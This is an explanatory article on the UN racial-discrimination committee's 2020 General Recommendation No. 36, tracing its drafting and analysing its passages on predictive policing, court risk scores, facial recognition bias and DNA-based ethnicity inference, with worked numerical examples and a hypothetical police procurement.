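# CERD General Recommendation No. 36 on racial profiling and policing algorithms

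## The Committee and the drafting of the recommendation, 2017 to 2020

The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD) adopted General Recommendation No. 36, its guidance on racial profiling by police and border officials, in November 2020. Racial profiling here means that police or other law enforcement officers rely, to any degree, on race, colour, descent or national or ethnic origin when they decide whom to investigate. Much of the text concerns street stops, identity checks and border searches, but two long passages cover software. Moeckli (2022), in *General Recommendation No. 36 (2020) on Preventing and Combating Racial Profiling*, described these passages as the first thorough treatment of the subject by an international human rights body.

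The Committee uses "algorithmic profiling" as an umbrella term for that software, which analyzes data for trends, patterns or correlations to guide law enforcement. Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Facial recognition software identifies a person, or verifies an identity, by comparing images of faces.

### The treaty and its monitors

The UN General Assembly adopted the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (the Convention) in 1965, and it entered into force in 1969. It binds the states that have ratified it. CERD's *Report of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination* (2019) puts their number at 181 in May 2019, and there were 182 when the recommendation came out. The Committee's 18 independent experts monitor how those states apply the Convention. They meet in Geneva for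 a few weeks at a time, and the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (the UN Human Rights Office) serves as their secretariat.

The Committee's experts spend most of their time reviewing state reports. A government reports on what it has done, the experts question its delegation in public, and the Committee then publishes concluding observations, its written findings and advice on that country. The Committee can also write to governments about urgent situations. Individuals can complain to it, but only against states that have agreed to the procedure, as 58 of the 181 had in 2019.

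In a general recommendation, the Committee tells all states what it understands the Convention to require on a single subject. These recommendations are authoritative but not legally binding. According to Moeckli, states and complainants still often invoke them, and courts occasionally do. The series has since reached No. 40, on reparatory justice for colonialism and slavery (UN Geneva, *Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Closes One Hundred and Eighteenth Session*, 2026).

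Japan's government reminded the Committee, in a two-paragraph comment on the draft of No. 36, that the text neither changes the Convention nor binds the states that are party to it. David Keane, who teaches law at Dublin City University, concluded from this comment in *Guidance at a critical moment* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2020) that the Committee should tie its guidance as closely as it can to the Convention's articles, which do bind those states. He thought the Committee had mostly done this but had neglected Article 4, on racist hate speech, and Article 5, which covers equal treatment by the justice system and protection from violence, including violence by officials.

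The words "racial profiling" appear nowhere in the Convention. In CERD's *General recommendation No. 36 (2020) on preventing and combating racial profiling* (2020), the Committee derived the ban mainly from Article 2, in which states undertake not to engage in racial discrimination, and from Article 5. It could also cite nearly twenty years of UN practice. At the 2001 World Conference against Racism in Durban, South Africa, governments adopted a Programme of Action that urged states to eliminate racial profiling. The "to any degree" definition comes from its paragraph 72. In General Recommendation No. 30 (2004), the Committee asked states to keep discrimination out of their counter-terrorism measures and to protect non-citizens from profiling. In No. 31 (2005), on criminal justice, it asked them to prevent stops and arrests "based solely on the physical appearance of a person". "Solely" is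 a weaker test than Durban's "to any degree", though the Committee also included any profiling that exposes a person to greater suspicion. No. 34 (2011) covered the profiling of people of African descent.

The landmark case came from a different body, the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Rosalind Williams Lecraft, a Black Spanish citizen, had complained about a police identity check. In *Williams Lecraft v. Spain* (2009), the Human Rights Committee became the first UN treaty committee to directly recognise racial profiling as unlawful discrimination. All of this work concerned human officers and did not yet address software.

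### From the 2017 discussion to the 2019 draft

The subject did not come up either when the Committee began the work that led to No. 36. On the afternoon of 29 November 2017, it held a public discussion whose title covered racial profiling, ethnic cleansing and "current global issues and challenges". Two of the five panellists spoke about the expulsion of the Rohingya from Myanmar and the aftermath of Sri Lanka's civil war. According to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Holds Thematic Discussion* (2017), Gay McDougall, a Committee member from the United States, set out the case on profiling. She argued that the problem goes beyond the bias of individual officers, because institutions decide to police whole communities disproportionately.

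Marie-Evelyne Petrus Barry, of the UN Working Group of Experts on People of African Descent, told the meeting that her group had found profiling by German police to be endemic. She also said that the United Kingdom was the only European country to collect data on ethnicity in stop and search. Speakers from the floor described the profiling of Roma in Spain, migrant workers from the Caucasus in Russia, and young people in Norway. One estimated that police in Spain stopped Roma ten times as often as other people. Global Migration Policy Associates observed that in Europe and North America presumed nationality often serves as a proxy for race. Such proxies, neutral-looking facts that reveal race, later became central to the Committee's account of biased data. But UN Geneva's long summary of the afternoon does not mention algorithms or artificial intelligence.

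At its session of November and December 2018, a year after the discussion, the Committee decided to write a general recommendation on racial profiling alone. It appointed Pastor Elias Murillo Martínez, its Colombian member, as rapporteur, and set up an informal drafting group to assist him. Keane recounts that Murillo Martínez had been instrumental in the adoption of No. 34. In a 2015 interview, Murillo Martínez had called profiling in the United States and Latin America especially worrisome. The Committee adopted a first draft at its next session, in spring 2019. It issued the text on 14 May and gave governments and campaigners until 30 June to comment.

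CERD's *Draft General recommendation No. 36* (2019) already had a section on "racial biases associated with artificial intelligence". The Committee later wrote that it had held debates with academics on AI and profiling, but gave no dates or names. The draft lists the points at which bias can enter a system: its design, the choice of datasets, the assumptions that developers build into those datasets, the model, and the way people use its results. In the final text the Committee credited that list to a 2018 report by David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression. This source probably explains why the draft's worked example of harm from facial recognition concerned software that sorts pictures for a search engine rather than policing, and why the rights at stake were those to receive information and to assemble.

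The rest of the draft section was just as loosely related to policing. The Committee mentioned jobs and higher education alongside the courts, called artificial intelligence "a great social improvement", and described the Convention as a "living instrument" that could adapt to it. The section's most concrete paragraph dealt with the secret scores that judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, while predictive policing took up only half a phrase.

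### The submissions

Keane counted 44 responses to the draft: ten from states, four from UN bodies, nine from national human rights institutions, fifteen from civil society organisations and six from regional human rights bodies. No African state or African human rights body commented.

By his account, everyone who commented on the passage on artificial intelligence welcomed it. The United Kingdom supported the Committee's "engagement with the issue of racial bias in artificial intelligence systems". The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights saw a potential for discrimination wherever algorithms inform decisions, and the UN Working Group of Experts on People of African Descent asked for especially careful review of technologies whose bias is hard to detect. Such general support commits a government to little. States were more guarded about their own laws and obligations. Besides Japan's reminder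 about legal force, France restated its position that statistics based on race and ethnicity are unconstitutional. The French objection affects algorithms indirectly, because without such data it is much harder to show that a system disadvantages one group.

Amnesty International (2019) went into far more detail. It wanted a wide definition of artificial intelligence, so that nobody could read the text as covering only machines that learn or imitate human thought. It proposed a new paragraph on predictive policing, and supported it with a simulation on crime data from Oakland, California, and the London police's plan to score suspected gang members for their risk of offending. It also cited British police trials of facial recognition. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and 2017, more than 98 per cent of the London system's alerts were false. In South Wales the share was at least 72 per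 cent with an older algorithm and at least 50 per cent with a newer one.

Those percentages are the share of alerts that were wrong. A system that scans a large crowd for a few wanted people can produce mostly false alerts while misidentifying only a small fraction of the faces. The percentages are also not broken down by race. On that point, Amnesty cited a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union, in which Amazon's Rekognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Eleven of the 28, or 39 per cent, were people of colour, compared with 20 per cent of Congress as a whole. The numbers are small, but they suggest the harm that the Committee was writing about.

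### 2020

Murillo Martínez's term on the Committee ended in January 2020 with the text unfinished, and Verene Shepherd, the Jamaican member, led the work until its adoption. In June 2020, while drafting continued, E. Tendayi Achiume, the UN Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism, published a report on racial discrimination in the design and use of emerging digital technologies (A/HRC/44/57). The report covered much more than law enforcement, so, as Moeckli points out, the Committee still had to work out the policing side. The Committee drew on the report twice in its final text, for the general warning that new technology can reproduce and reinforce bias and for a description of facial recognition.

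On 25 May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man. In a June statement under its early warning procedure, the Committee called the killing "horrific" and connected racial profiling with the repeated killing of unarmed African Americans. That month the UN Human Rights Council asked the High Commissioner for a report on systemic racism and police violence, as UN Geneva (2020) noted when the Committee opened its November session.

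The dates only partly support reading the final text as a product of the summer of 2020. The Committee had included algorithms in the draft a year before Floyd died. The words "by Law Enforcement Officials", which it added to the title, look like a response to the protests. Keane introduces them in that context, but he also traces them to comments on the 2019 draft. In one of these, a branch of the UN Human Rights Office pointed out that the draft was already mainly about law enforcement. The final text does not mention Floyd or the June statement, an omission Keane regretted.

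The Committee adopted the recommendation at its session of 16 to 24 November 2020. The advance unedited version, which Keane quotes, is dated 24 November, and the UN issued the edited document on 17 December with small differences of wording. At least one error remained after editing. Paragraph 67 refers companies to "paragraph 27 above" for a list of problems with data, but paragraph 27 is about hate speech and the list is in paragraph 32, presumably because someone renumbered the text late on. The Committee mentioned the risk of algorithmic bias in the first sentence of its press release, which Scoop published as *UN Committee Issues Recommendations To Combat Racial Profiling*.

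### What changed between the draft and the final text

| | Draft, May 2019 | Final text, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 40 paragraphs | 69 paragraphs |
| How algorithms discriminate | 4 paragraphs (21–24) | 6 paragraphs (31–36) |
| Recommendations on AI | 6 paragraphs (35–40) | 12 paragraphs (58–69) |
| Predictive policing | Half a phrase on predicting crime | A paragraph of its own (33) |
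| Errors in facial recognition | "Up to 20 per cent" for women and people with darker skin | Accuracy may differ by colour, ethnicity or gender; no figure |
| Oversight of AI | Police oversight bodies with technical staff | Independent bodies that monitor the public sector; nothing on technical staff |
| Who should act on training, recruitment and data | Mostly the law enforcement agencies | Mostly states |

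The small wording change in the last row matters because the Convention binds states, not police forces directly. The Committee had written that law enforcement agencies should recruit more diverse staff, and it changed this to say that states should ensure that they do. A reviewer in Geneva can raise this with a government delegation.

The facial recognition figure had come from a talk that the researcher Joy Buolamwini gave in 2018 at Wikimania, a conference for Wikipedia contributors. The Committee cited two research papers she had co-written instead and left the figure out. This made the passage less striking but easier to defend, since error rates vary widely between systems. The Committee also dropped a claim that profiling may push the people it targets towards "illegitimate or criminal lifestyles", which was a liability in a document against stereotyping.

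The Committee largely replaced "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic profiling" in its diagnosis of the problem, but kept "Artificial intelligence" as the heading over the recommendations. Keane attributes the new term to the Group of Independent Eminent Experts on the Durban Declaration, a UN panel that had suggested that name for the subject, and he believes the phrase entered international human rights law by this route. He may well be right that the panel prompted the change, but the Committee took its definition of the term from a 2018 guide by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, so the phrase was already in use. The agency had also commented on the draft. The change largely achieved what Amnesty had wanted from a wide definition, since "any step-by-step computerized technique" for finding patterns in data covers a simple points score as well as a neural network.

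Keane credits Amnesty with getting predictive policing into the text. Here and elsewhere he infers influence from changes in wording, because the Committee's footnotes credited only two submissions, one from the Arab Human Rights Committee on the definition of profiling and one from Nicaragua on the role of national human rights institutions. A match between a request and a later change is decent evidence, but several organisations may have asked for the same thing, and the Committee had also talked to academics. The evidence for Amnesty's influence is stronger than most because the final text contains much else that it had requested, including public disclosure of the systems in use, a defined purpose for each of them and repeated human rights assessments. The Committee also twice cited the Toronto Declaration, a 2018 statement on discrimination in machine learning that Amnesty had prepared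 with the digital rights group Access Now. It also replaced its own 2019 definition of racial profiling with Durban's, which includes the phrase "to any degree" that Amnesty had emphasised. Moeckli later criticised this choice as too broad.

Other requests failed. Amnesty had asked the Committee to address all government agencies, arguing that police are not the only officials who can discriminate with software. Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, wanted the recommendation to cover welfare and other services. In paragraph 12, the Committee acknowledged that artificial intelligence in access to social services could deepen racism, but it confined itself to law enforcement and declared many other uses outside its scope. Paragraphs 62 and 64 nevertheless refer to the public sector in general. A campaigner against a welfare algorithm could quote them, but would have to address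 the limit in paragraph 12.

Amnesty International had also proposed that states avoid "black box" systems, those that nobody can properly explain or hold to account, and never use them in high-risk contexts. The Committee asked instead for transparency and for meaningful explanations of how systems work. If a vendor could not explain its product, Amnesty's wording would bar the police from using it in a high-risk setting, whereas under the Committee's wording they would fall short of a standard but face no automatic bar. The Committee also left out Amnesty's proposed rule that artificial intelligence may support but not replace human decisions, and nothing in the twelve paragraphs on artificial intelligence requires an officer or a judge to make the final decision.

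## How the text says algorithms produce racial profiling

### Relying on race "to any degree"

In paragraph 18, the Committee gives the definition of racial profiling that it took from Durban. The definition covers reliance on race "to any degree", so race need not be an officer's only or main reason. Paragraph 13 lists four elements common to existing definitions, including the absence of objective criteria or reasonable justification, but the Committee left that element out of its own definition.

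In *Introductory Note to General Recommendation No. 36 (2020)*, Moeckli doubts that anyone can sensibly condemn a police practice without asking whether it had objective grounds. He separates predictive profiles, which pick out people who may be involved in a future or undiscovered crime, from descriptive profiles, which summarise the evidence about a particular crime. Officers who look for someone matching a witness's description of a robber's skin colour rely on race to some degree, so their search is racial profiling on a literal reading of paragraph 18.

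Amnesty International had pressed for this breadth, but it had also proposed avoiding the problem by applying the definition only "in the absence of a suspect description". The Committee left out that exception. Moeckli's objection to the drafting is sound, though the Committee probably did not intend the result. Paragraph 49 lets police publish an alleged offender's presumed race where strictly necessary, as in a wanted notice, which would be pointless if officers could not act on it.

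The definition may be too narrow for software. A program that forecasts crime from postal codes and past arrests never receives anyone's race, so it is unclear whether officers who follow its forecasts "rely" on race. Amnesty had asked the Committee to make clear that profiling requires no intention to discriminate and can result from seemingly neutral policies. The Committee did not settle the point. In paragraph 32 it lists proxies among the faults that "may contribute to negative outcomes", but does not call their use profiling. In paragraph 64(d) it asks states to make public bodies and companies avoid "disparate or disproportionate impact" on protected groups, meaning a markedly worse effect, whether or not anyone intended it. That would cover proxies, but the paragraph is only guidance.

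Article 1 of the Convention defines racial discrimination as a distinction based on race or the other listed grounds that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. In General Recommendation No. 14 (1993), the Committee took "effect" to include an unjustifiable disparate impact. In *Ukraine v. Russia* (2024), the International Court of Justice similarly held that a neutral measure can amount to racial discrimination if convincing evidence shows a disparate adverse effect on one group and nothing unrelated to race explains it. A postal-code model could therefore breach the Convention even if it falls outside paragraph 18. The Committee's and the Court's tests also allow for the justification that Moeckli found missing.

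### Opacity and faulty data

The Committee begins, in paragraph 31, by accepting that software may make police decisions more accurate and efficient. It also warns that software may reproduce bias, and argues that discrimination by an algorithm is often harder to detect than discrimination by a person, and so harder to contest.

British police have run facial recognition searches on their national database since 2013. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned only in late November 2025 that the algorithm was biased, despite regular contact with the government and police about such systems, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). If the regulator did not know, someone the software had wrongly matched had little chance of finding out about the bias.

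Still, software is in one respect easier to examine than a police officer. A laboratory can run thousands of searches through the same program and count the errors for each ethnic group. This kind of testing revealed the British bias. The opacity that worried the Committee seems to result at least as much from secrecy as from technical complexity.

In paragraph 32, the Committee kept the draft's list of points where bias can enter, from a system's design to the use of its results, and added four faults in data. The data may record protected characteristics such as ethnicity. They may contain proxies for those characteristics, and the Committee's example is the postal code in a segregated city. They may reflect past discrimination, such as in whom the police arrested. Or they may be badly selected, incomplete, incorrect or outdated.

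Deleting ethnicity data achieves little if developers keep postal codes, which can indicate ethnicity. Developers also need ethnicity data to check for bias. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026), British tools for predicting reoffending exclude race as an input, but their developers compare results across ethnic groups. Past discrimination is much harder to remove, because even fully accurate arrest records can give a false picture of who commits crime.

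### Predictive policing and the feedback loop

For predictive policing, the Committee relied on *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* by Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019). They identified thirteen US jurisdictions that had used or developed such tools while courts or government investigators were dealing with corrupt, racially biased or otherwise unlawful policing there. By comparing dates, they found that in nine of these, data from the unlawful period had been available to train or inform the system.

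The study's three detailed cases differ in strength. In Chicago, tainted data went directly into the city's system. In New Orleans, the evidence suggested an extremely high risk that this happened or could happen. In Maricopa County, Arizona, officials had disclosed too little for a proper assessment. The study establishes exposure to bad data but does not measure how wrong any forecast was. Bad data can also understate crime. In New York, some commanders had persuaded victims not to file complaints, to keep the figures for serious crime low.

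In paragraph 33, the Committee described how biased arrest data may steer officers back to the same neighbourhood, where they make more arrests, which then confirm the forecast. In an invented example, districts A and B each have 100 offences a month, but past arrests stand at 60 in A and 40 in B because police used to patrol A more. Each month's arrests equal the number of offences multiplied by the district's share of patrols.

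Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but police have made 60 arrests in A and 40 in B. If commanders allocate patrols in proportion to past arrests, A gets 60 per cent of them. Over the next month, police make another 60 arrests in A and 40 in B. The totals are now 120 and 80, which is the same ratio, so the patrol split does not change. This repeats every month, and commanders can never tell from the arrest data that crime is equal in the two districts.

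Now suppose that commanders send 80 per cent of patrols to whichever district has more recorded arrests. After one month the totals are 140 and 60, so A accounts for 70 per cent of arrests. After two months they are 220 and 80, or 73 per cent. After *n* months, A's share is (60 + 80*n*) / (100 + 100*n*), which approaches 80 per cent. The record gets steadily worse, although nobody's behaviour in either district has changed.

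The illustration depends on arrests rising with patrols. That is realistic for drug possession, which police mostly discover by searching people, but much less so for burglary, which victims report themselves. Kristian Lum and William Isaac chose drug crime for their 2016 simulation in Oakland, California, a study Amnesty had put before the Committee. They rebuilt the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial forecasting product, and ran it on police records of drug offences. Gebru (2019) recounts in *Race and Gender* that survey data suggested drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, while police records of it were concentrated in mostly Black neighbourhoods. The algorithm sent officers back to those neighbourhoods, and Lum and Isaac calculated that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white ones.

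No Oakland officer acted on these forecasts. Richardson and colleagues note that some vendors exclude arrest and stop data because of such bias, but that it is much less clear how vendors deal with subtler bias, such as in records of calls for help. In a field experiment in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), two of whom had helped to found PredPol, compared days when officers followed the software with days when they followed maps by human analysts. The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly. This is evidence that the software added no new bias to policing in Los Angeles, but it cannot show that the existing pattern of arrests was fair.

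Evidence on whether the software works has become less favourable. Jorgensen and colleagues concluded from a short review that evaluations have not shown such tools to prevent crime, though the two they cite date from 2014 and 2016. In 2023, journalists at The Markup compared 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with reported crimes and found that fewer than one in 200 matched. Jorgensen and colleagues regard forecasts for a precise time and place as especially doubtful, because few recorded crimes fall into any small area. Police can identify long-lasting hotspots of violence more reliably by combining their own data with hospital and ambulance records, which depend less on where officers patrol.

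### Risk scores in the courts

In paragraph 34 the Committee extended the argument to judges who consult a score when deciding on bail or a sentence. It described software that uses a person's criminal record, family, friends, work and schooling to calculate how much of a "danger" they pose, usually by a secret method. The only source it cited there was "Machine Bias", a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica.

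ProPublica obtained the risk scores that software called COMPAS had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who faced no new charges, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did face new charges, 48 per cent of white defendants had mistakenly been given a low score, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants.

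Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a score meant about the same thing whatever a person's race. In ProPublica's own data, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with a medium or high score went on to face new charges. Both sides' figures were correct. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60 per cent of those with a high score and 30 per cent of those with a low score are rearrested. The first group has 60 people with high scores and the second has 30. Of the 52 people in the first group who are not rearrested, 24 had a high score (46 per cent), compared with 12 of 61 in the second (20 per cent). Researchers soon proved that no imperfect score can avoid this conflict when two groups have different rearrest rates.

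The Committee cited the investigation but not the reply, so a reader of paragraph 34 would not learn that the dispute involves a choice between two kinds of fairness. The reply does not remove the underlying concern, however. COMPAS predicts rearrest, and if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can be fair by Northpointe's test and still reproduce that bias. Jorgensen and colleagues make this point about current tools, the best of which are right nearly 70 per cent of the time. They also held a workshop for 30 police officers, academics and community representatives in the UK. All four groups that rated individual risk prediction called it unacceptable, while none of the three that rated hotspot forecasting did. The organisers had recruited mainly through networks concerned with racial bias, so the ratings are informed opinion rather than a measure of public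 attitudes.

### Facial recognition

Paragraph 35 raises two concerns about facial recognition. Governments can use it to follow particular groups and record their movements, and its accuracy may differ by colour, ethnicity or gender. Better software can reduce the differences in accuracy, but it makes the first problem worse because a more accurate system is more effective for surveillance.

On accuracy, the Committee cited two papers co-written by Joy Buolamwini about a related technology, programs that guess whether a face is male or female. In "Gender Shades" (2018), she and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by skin type. According to Gebru, error rates were at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men but reached about 35 per cent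 for darker-skinned women. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies' programs had improved. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21 to 1.5 per cent, while Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31 per cent of them.

Police use facial recognition to match a face to a name, which is a different task from guessing someone's gender. The Committee did not cite a report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in December 2019, eleven months before the Committee adopted its text. That report would have been better and more direct evidence for paragraph 35 than the studies the Committee chose. It found that rates of false positives, in which software mistakes one person for another, often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100,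 and were highest for East Asian and for West and East African people. Rates of false negatives, in which software fails to recognise the same person in two photographs, usually varied by less than a factor of three.

In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that new face recognition algorithms had moved to the top of the rankings, but differences between demographic groups persisted. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, poor lighting explains many false negatives, but false positives occur even in pristine photographs, and one possible cause is that developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group. Better cameras will therefore not solve the problem of false positives, which matter most for wrongful suspicion.

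The clearest evidence about a system in police use comes from the UK, in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory tested the Cognitec algorithm that police forces use to search some 19 million custody photographs. It took pictures of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for film extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 police images. When the right person was in the database, the algorithm ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The disparities appeared when the person was absent and the correct answer was "no match". The share of such searches that returned a false candidate depended on the threshold, the similarity score that a face must reach before the software lists it:

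| Group | False candidates at threshold 0.8 | Correct matches found at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false candidate rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. The whole test had 3,914 such searches, so the white figure represents one or two errors at most, and the ratio of 100 between Asian and white people is imprecise. The difference was still statistically significant. At 0.9 the algorithm returned no false candidates but missed about 8 per cent of correct matches. The people at risk from a low threshold are those whose photographs are already in the database, who may become suspects in a crime they had nothing to do with.

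Police could therefore choose the setting. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces successfully pressed to keep the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, conceded in its *Summary* (2025) of the test that at the setting police use, the algorithm is more likely to wrongly list people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It stressed that trained staff check every result and that it had bought a replacement. According to a second Home Office *Summary* (2025), the same laboratory found settings at which the new algorithm, made by Idemia, shows no significant demographic variation. A UK Parliament committee later asked whether forces outside the pilot were still using the old algorithm.

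Results for live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, also depend on the threshold. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences at two of the three settings tested for equity, but does not report the same for the third. A test with only about 400 subjects can also miss moderate differences. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) records that Essex Police paused its live system after finding potential accuracy and bias risks. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, a study for the force had found that, at a threshold that avoided false identifications of Black people, the software more often missed wanted people who were not Black. Fewer innocent people faced arrest, but a Black person on the watchlist was more likely to be caught than a white one.

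Even when an algorithm has equal error rates, profiling can enter through the way people use its results, the last of the Committee's entry points. In November 2026, police inspectors found that some British investigators did not know that a match is a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Officers also choose whom to scan, and improving the algorithm would not change that. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), also relaying the Guardian, gives figures for a small number of phone-based checks in 2025. People from ethnic minorities made up 24 per cent of the 271 people scanned, compared with 11 per cent of those arrested in the area and 7 per cent of its population.

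### DNA testing

Paragraph 36 is the weakest part of the Committee's account. It starts with algorithms that authorities use to infer a person's ethnicity or nationality from DNA. The Committee asserts a scientific consensus that there are "no direct linkages" between DNA and ethnicity or nationality, then condemns "the use of DNA profiling by States and law enforcement authorities".

DNA profiling normally means comparing a small set of genetic markers from a crime scene with a suspect's to see whether they come from the same person. It requires no guess about ethnicity, and it has freed many wrongly convicted people. Read literally, the Committee's paragraph condemns this use as well. Moeckli takes the paragraph to concern only tests for ethnicity or nationality, and its opening sentence supports him. The Committee's only source is *Race After Technology* (2019), a book by the sociologist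 Ruha Benjamin, which it cited for the claim that police have used DNA results to portray minorities as violent. It gave no reference for the scientific consensus.

The Committee is plainly right about nationality, since citizenship is a legal status and leaves no trace in the genome. Ethnicity is less simple. Noah Rosenberg and colleagues (2002) compared 1,056 people from 52 populations and found that differences between individuals within the same population account for 93 to 95 per cent of genetic variation. They could still use the remainder to sort people into clusters that largely matched the major regions of the world. John Novembre and colleagues (2008) used far more markers and placed half of their European subjects within 310 kilometres of their reported origin. DNA can therefore give a statistical estimate of where someone's ancestors lived. Ancestry often correlates with ethnicity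 but does not determine it, because ethnicity also depends on culture and on how people identify themselves. The Committee's sentence is defensible only if "direct" is read strictly.

The Committee did not need the scientific claim, because border officers who single people out by their inferred ancestry are relying on descent or ethnic origin, which paragraph 18 covers however accurate the test is. An ancestry estimate from blood an unknown attacker left at a crime scene is closer to a witness's description, and the exception Amnesty proposed would have been useful in such cases.

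## What the text asks of states and companies

CERD's demands on police software are in the last twelve paragraphs of the recommendation (58 to 69) and in four earlier ones on training and data (43 to 45 and 51). CERD addressed nearly all of these demands to states and usually wrote "should", because the text is guidance. The paragraphs do not follow the order in which a police force would meet the demands, so it helps to imagine a force buying a system.

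Suppose a city police force wants software that compares security camera stills with its two million custody photographs, and later hopes to connect the software to live cameras at the main railway station. One in five of the people the force searches for belongs to an ethnic minority.

### Before the purchase

Under paragraph 58, a state should adopt "appropriate legislative, administrative and other measures" before it signs a contract for a system. These should determine the system's purpose and regulate its use as precisely as possible. The Committee lists ten rights that the measures should protect, including privacy, the presumption of innocence and freedom of peaceful assembly. In the example, a law might let police use the software to identify suspects in violent crimes but not people at a demonstration. The station cameras would need separate rules, because scanning every passenger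 is a different purpose from searching for one suspect. The Committee does not require an act of parliament, so a government could argue that a ministerial order is enough.

The next step is to assess the system's effect on human rights, "wherever possible" before development or acquisition, and at the very least before and during use (paragraph 60). Assessors should look for discrimination by race and ethnic origin, both alone and in combination with sex, age, disability and other characteristics. In the British test of police facial recognition, a single figure for all Black people would have hidden how much worse the software did with Black women.

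The Committee also wants "community impact assessments" that include the groups affected, but it did not define the term or say how much influence those groups should have. It cited a 2018 declaration on machine learning that called for affected groups to have "decision-making power" in design, testing and review (reproduced in Amnesty International, *The Toronto Declaration*, 2021). Under the Committee's wording, a city could hold a public meeting, record the objections and still buy the software.

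In one sentence of paragraph 43, the Committee asks for procurement policies with mandatory terms that prohibit racial discrimination, but it offers no model clause. A general promise not to discriminate would give a city buying police software little to enforce. A useful contract would state the highest acceptable error rate for each ethnic group at the setting the police will use, give outsiders the right to test the software, and let the city cancel if the results are bad. Several of the Committee's later demands depend on procurement, because once the city has paid, the vendor has little reason to let anyone inspect its product.

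Under paragraphs 43 to 45, states should also train data analysts, judges and police officers on racial discrimination, and help civil society organisations learn about algorithmic bias. National human rights institutions can help to train police and audit new tools. An analyst needs more than human rights training to recognise that a threshold is too low, and an audit needs engineers as well as lawyers. The help for civil society organisations responds to the Committee's observation in paragraph 31 that human rights defenders generally lack the technical means to detect discriminatory software.

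### The pilot

Paragraph 59 adds that, before "national deployment" of facial recognition, states should consider a pilot period supervised by an independent body whose members reflect the diversity of the population. This wording is weak because a government that considers a pilot and decides against it has done what the Committee asked, and a city police force could say that its deployment is not national.

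A pilot also has to be large enough to reveal the problem. Suppose that when the person sought is not in the database, the software wrongly lists someone else in 2 per cent of searches for minority people and 0.1 per cent of searches for others. If the pilot includes only 50 such searches for minority people, the chance of seeing no errors among them is 0.98 to the power of 50, or 36 per cent. With 500 searches, the chance is practically zero. The testers must also know who is in the pictures, which usually means recruiting volunteers.

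The Committee attributed misidentification to "a lack of representation in data collection" and did not mention the match threshold. A pilot at a strict threshold is weak evidence of how the system will perform if officers relax the threshold afterwards.

### In use

Under paragraph 61, once the system is running, the city should publicly disclose that it uses the software and explain how it works, what data it relies on and what the police do to prevent harm. Under paragraph 60, researchers and civil society groups should also have access to the code.

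Access to the code would help outsiders check a simple points score, because they could see how much each arrest or address adds. It is much less useful for facial recognition, which depends mostly on numbers learned in training, and nobody can find an ethnic disparity by reading those numbers. Outsiders would learn more by running their own test photographs through the system, but the Committee did not specifically request this kind of testing.

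In paragraph 62, the Committee asks states to give independent oversight bodies a mandate to monitor the public sector's use of artificial intelligence and to assess it against criteria that conform with the Convention. It does not say that these bodies should be able to demand documents or halt a system, or that police must report problems to them. The British data protection regulator was late to discover bias in police software, which suggests that these omissions matter.

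Monitoring should continue throughout the system's life. In the example, the police would need to repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the software or officers change the threshold. They would also need to repeat it before connecting the station cameras, because poor lighting and moving faces make recognition harder.

### When something goes wrong

Suppose police arrest a man because the software matched him to a robbery, though he was in another city at the time. Paragraph 65 asks states to investigate "all instances of algorithmic bias" and impose sanctions. But one wrong match does not establish bias, because a fair system also makes mistakes. The man's lawyer would need error rates for each ethnic group, which the police or the vendor would hold.

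The Committee did not say whether the sanctions should fall on the officer, the force or the vendor, or whether anyone must have been at fault. If a state punished every disparity, including those a force found and corrected itself, police would have a good reason not to look for them. A sensible government would reserve penalties for those who ignored or concealed a known problem.

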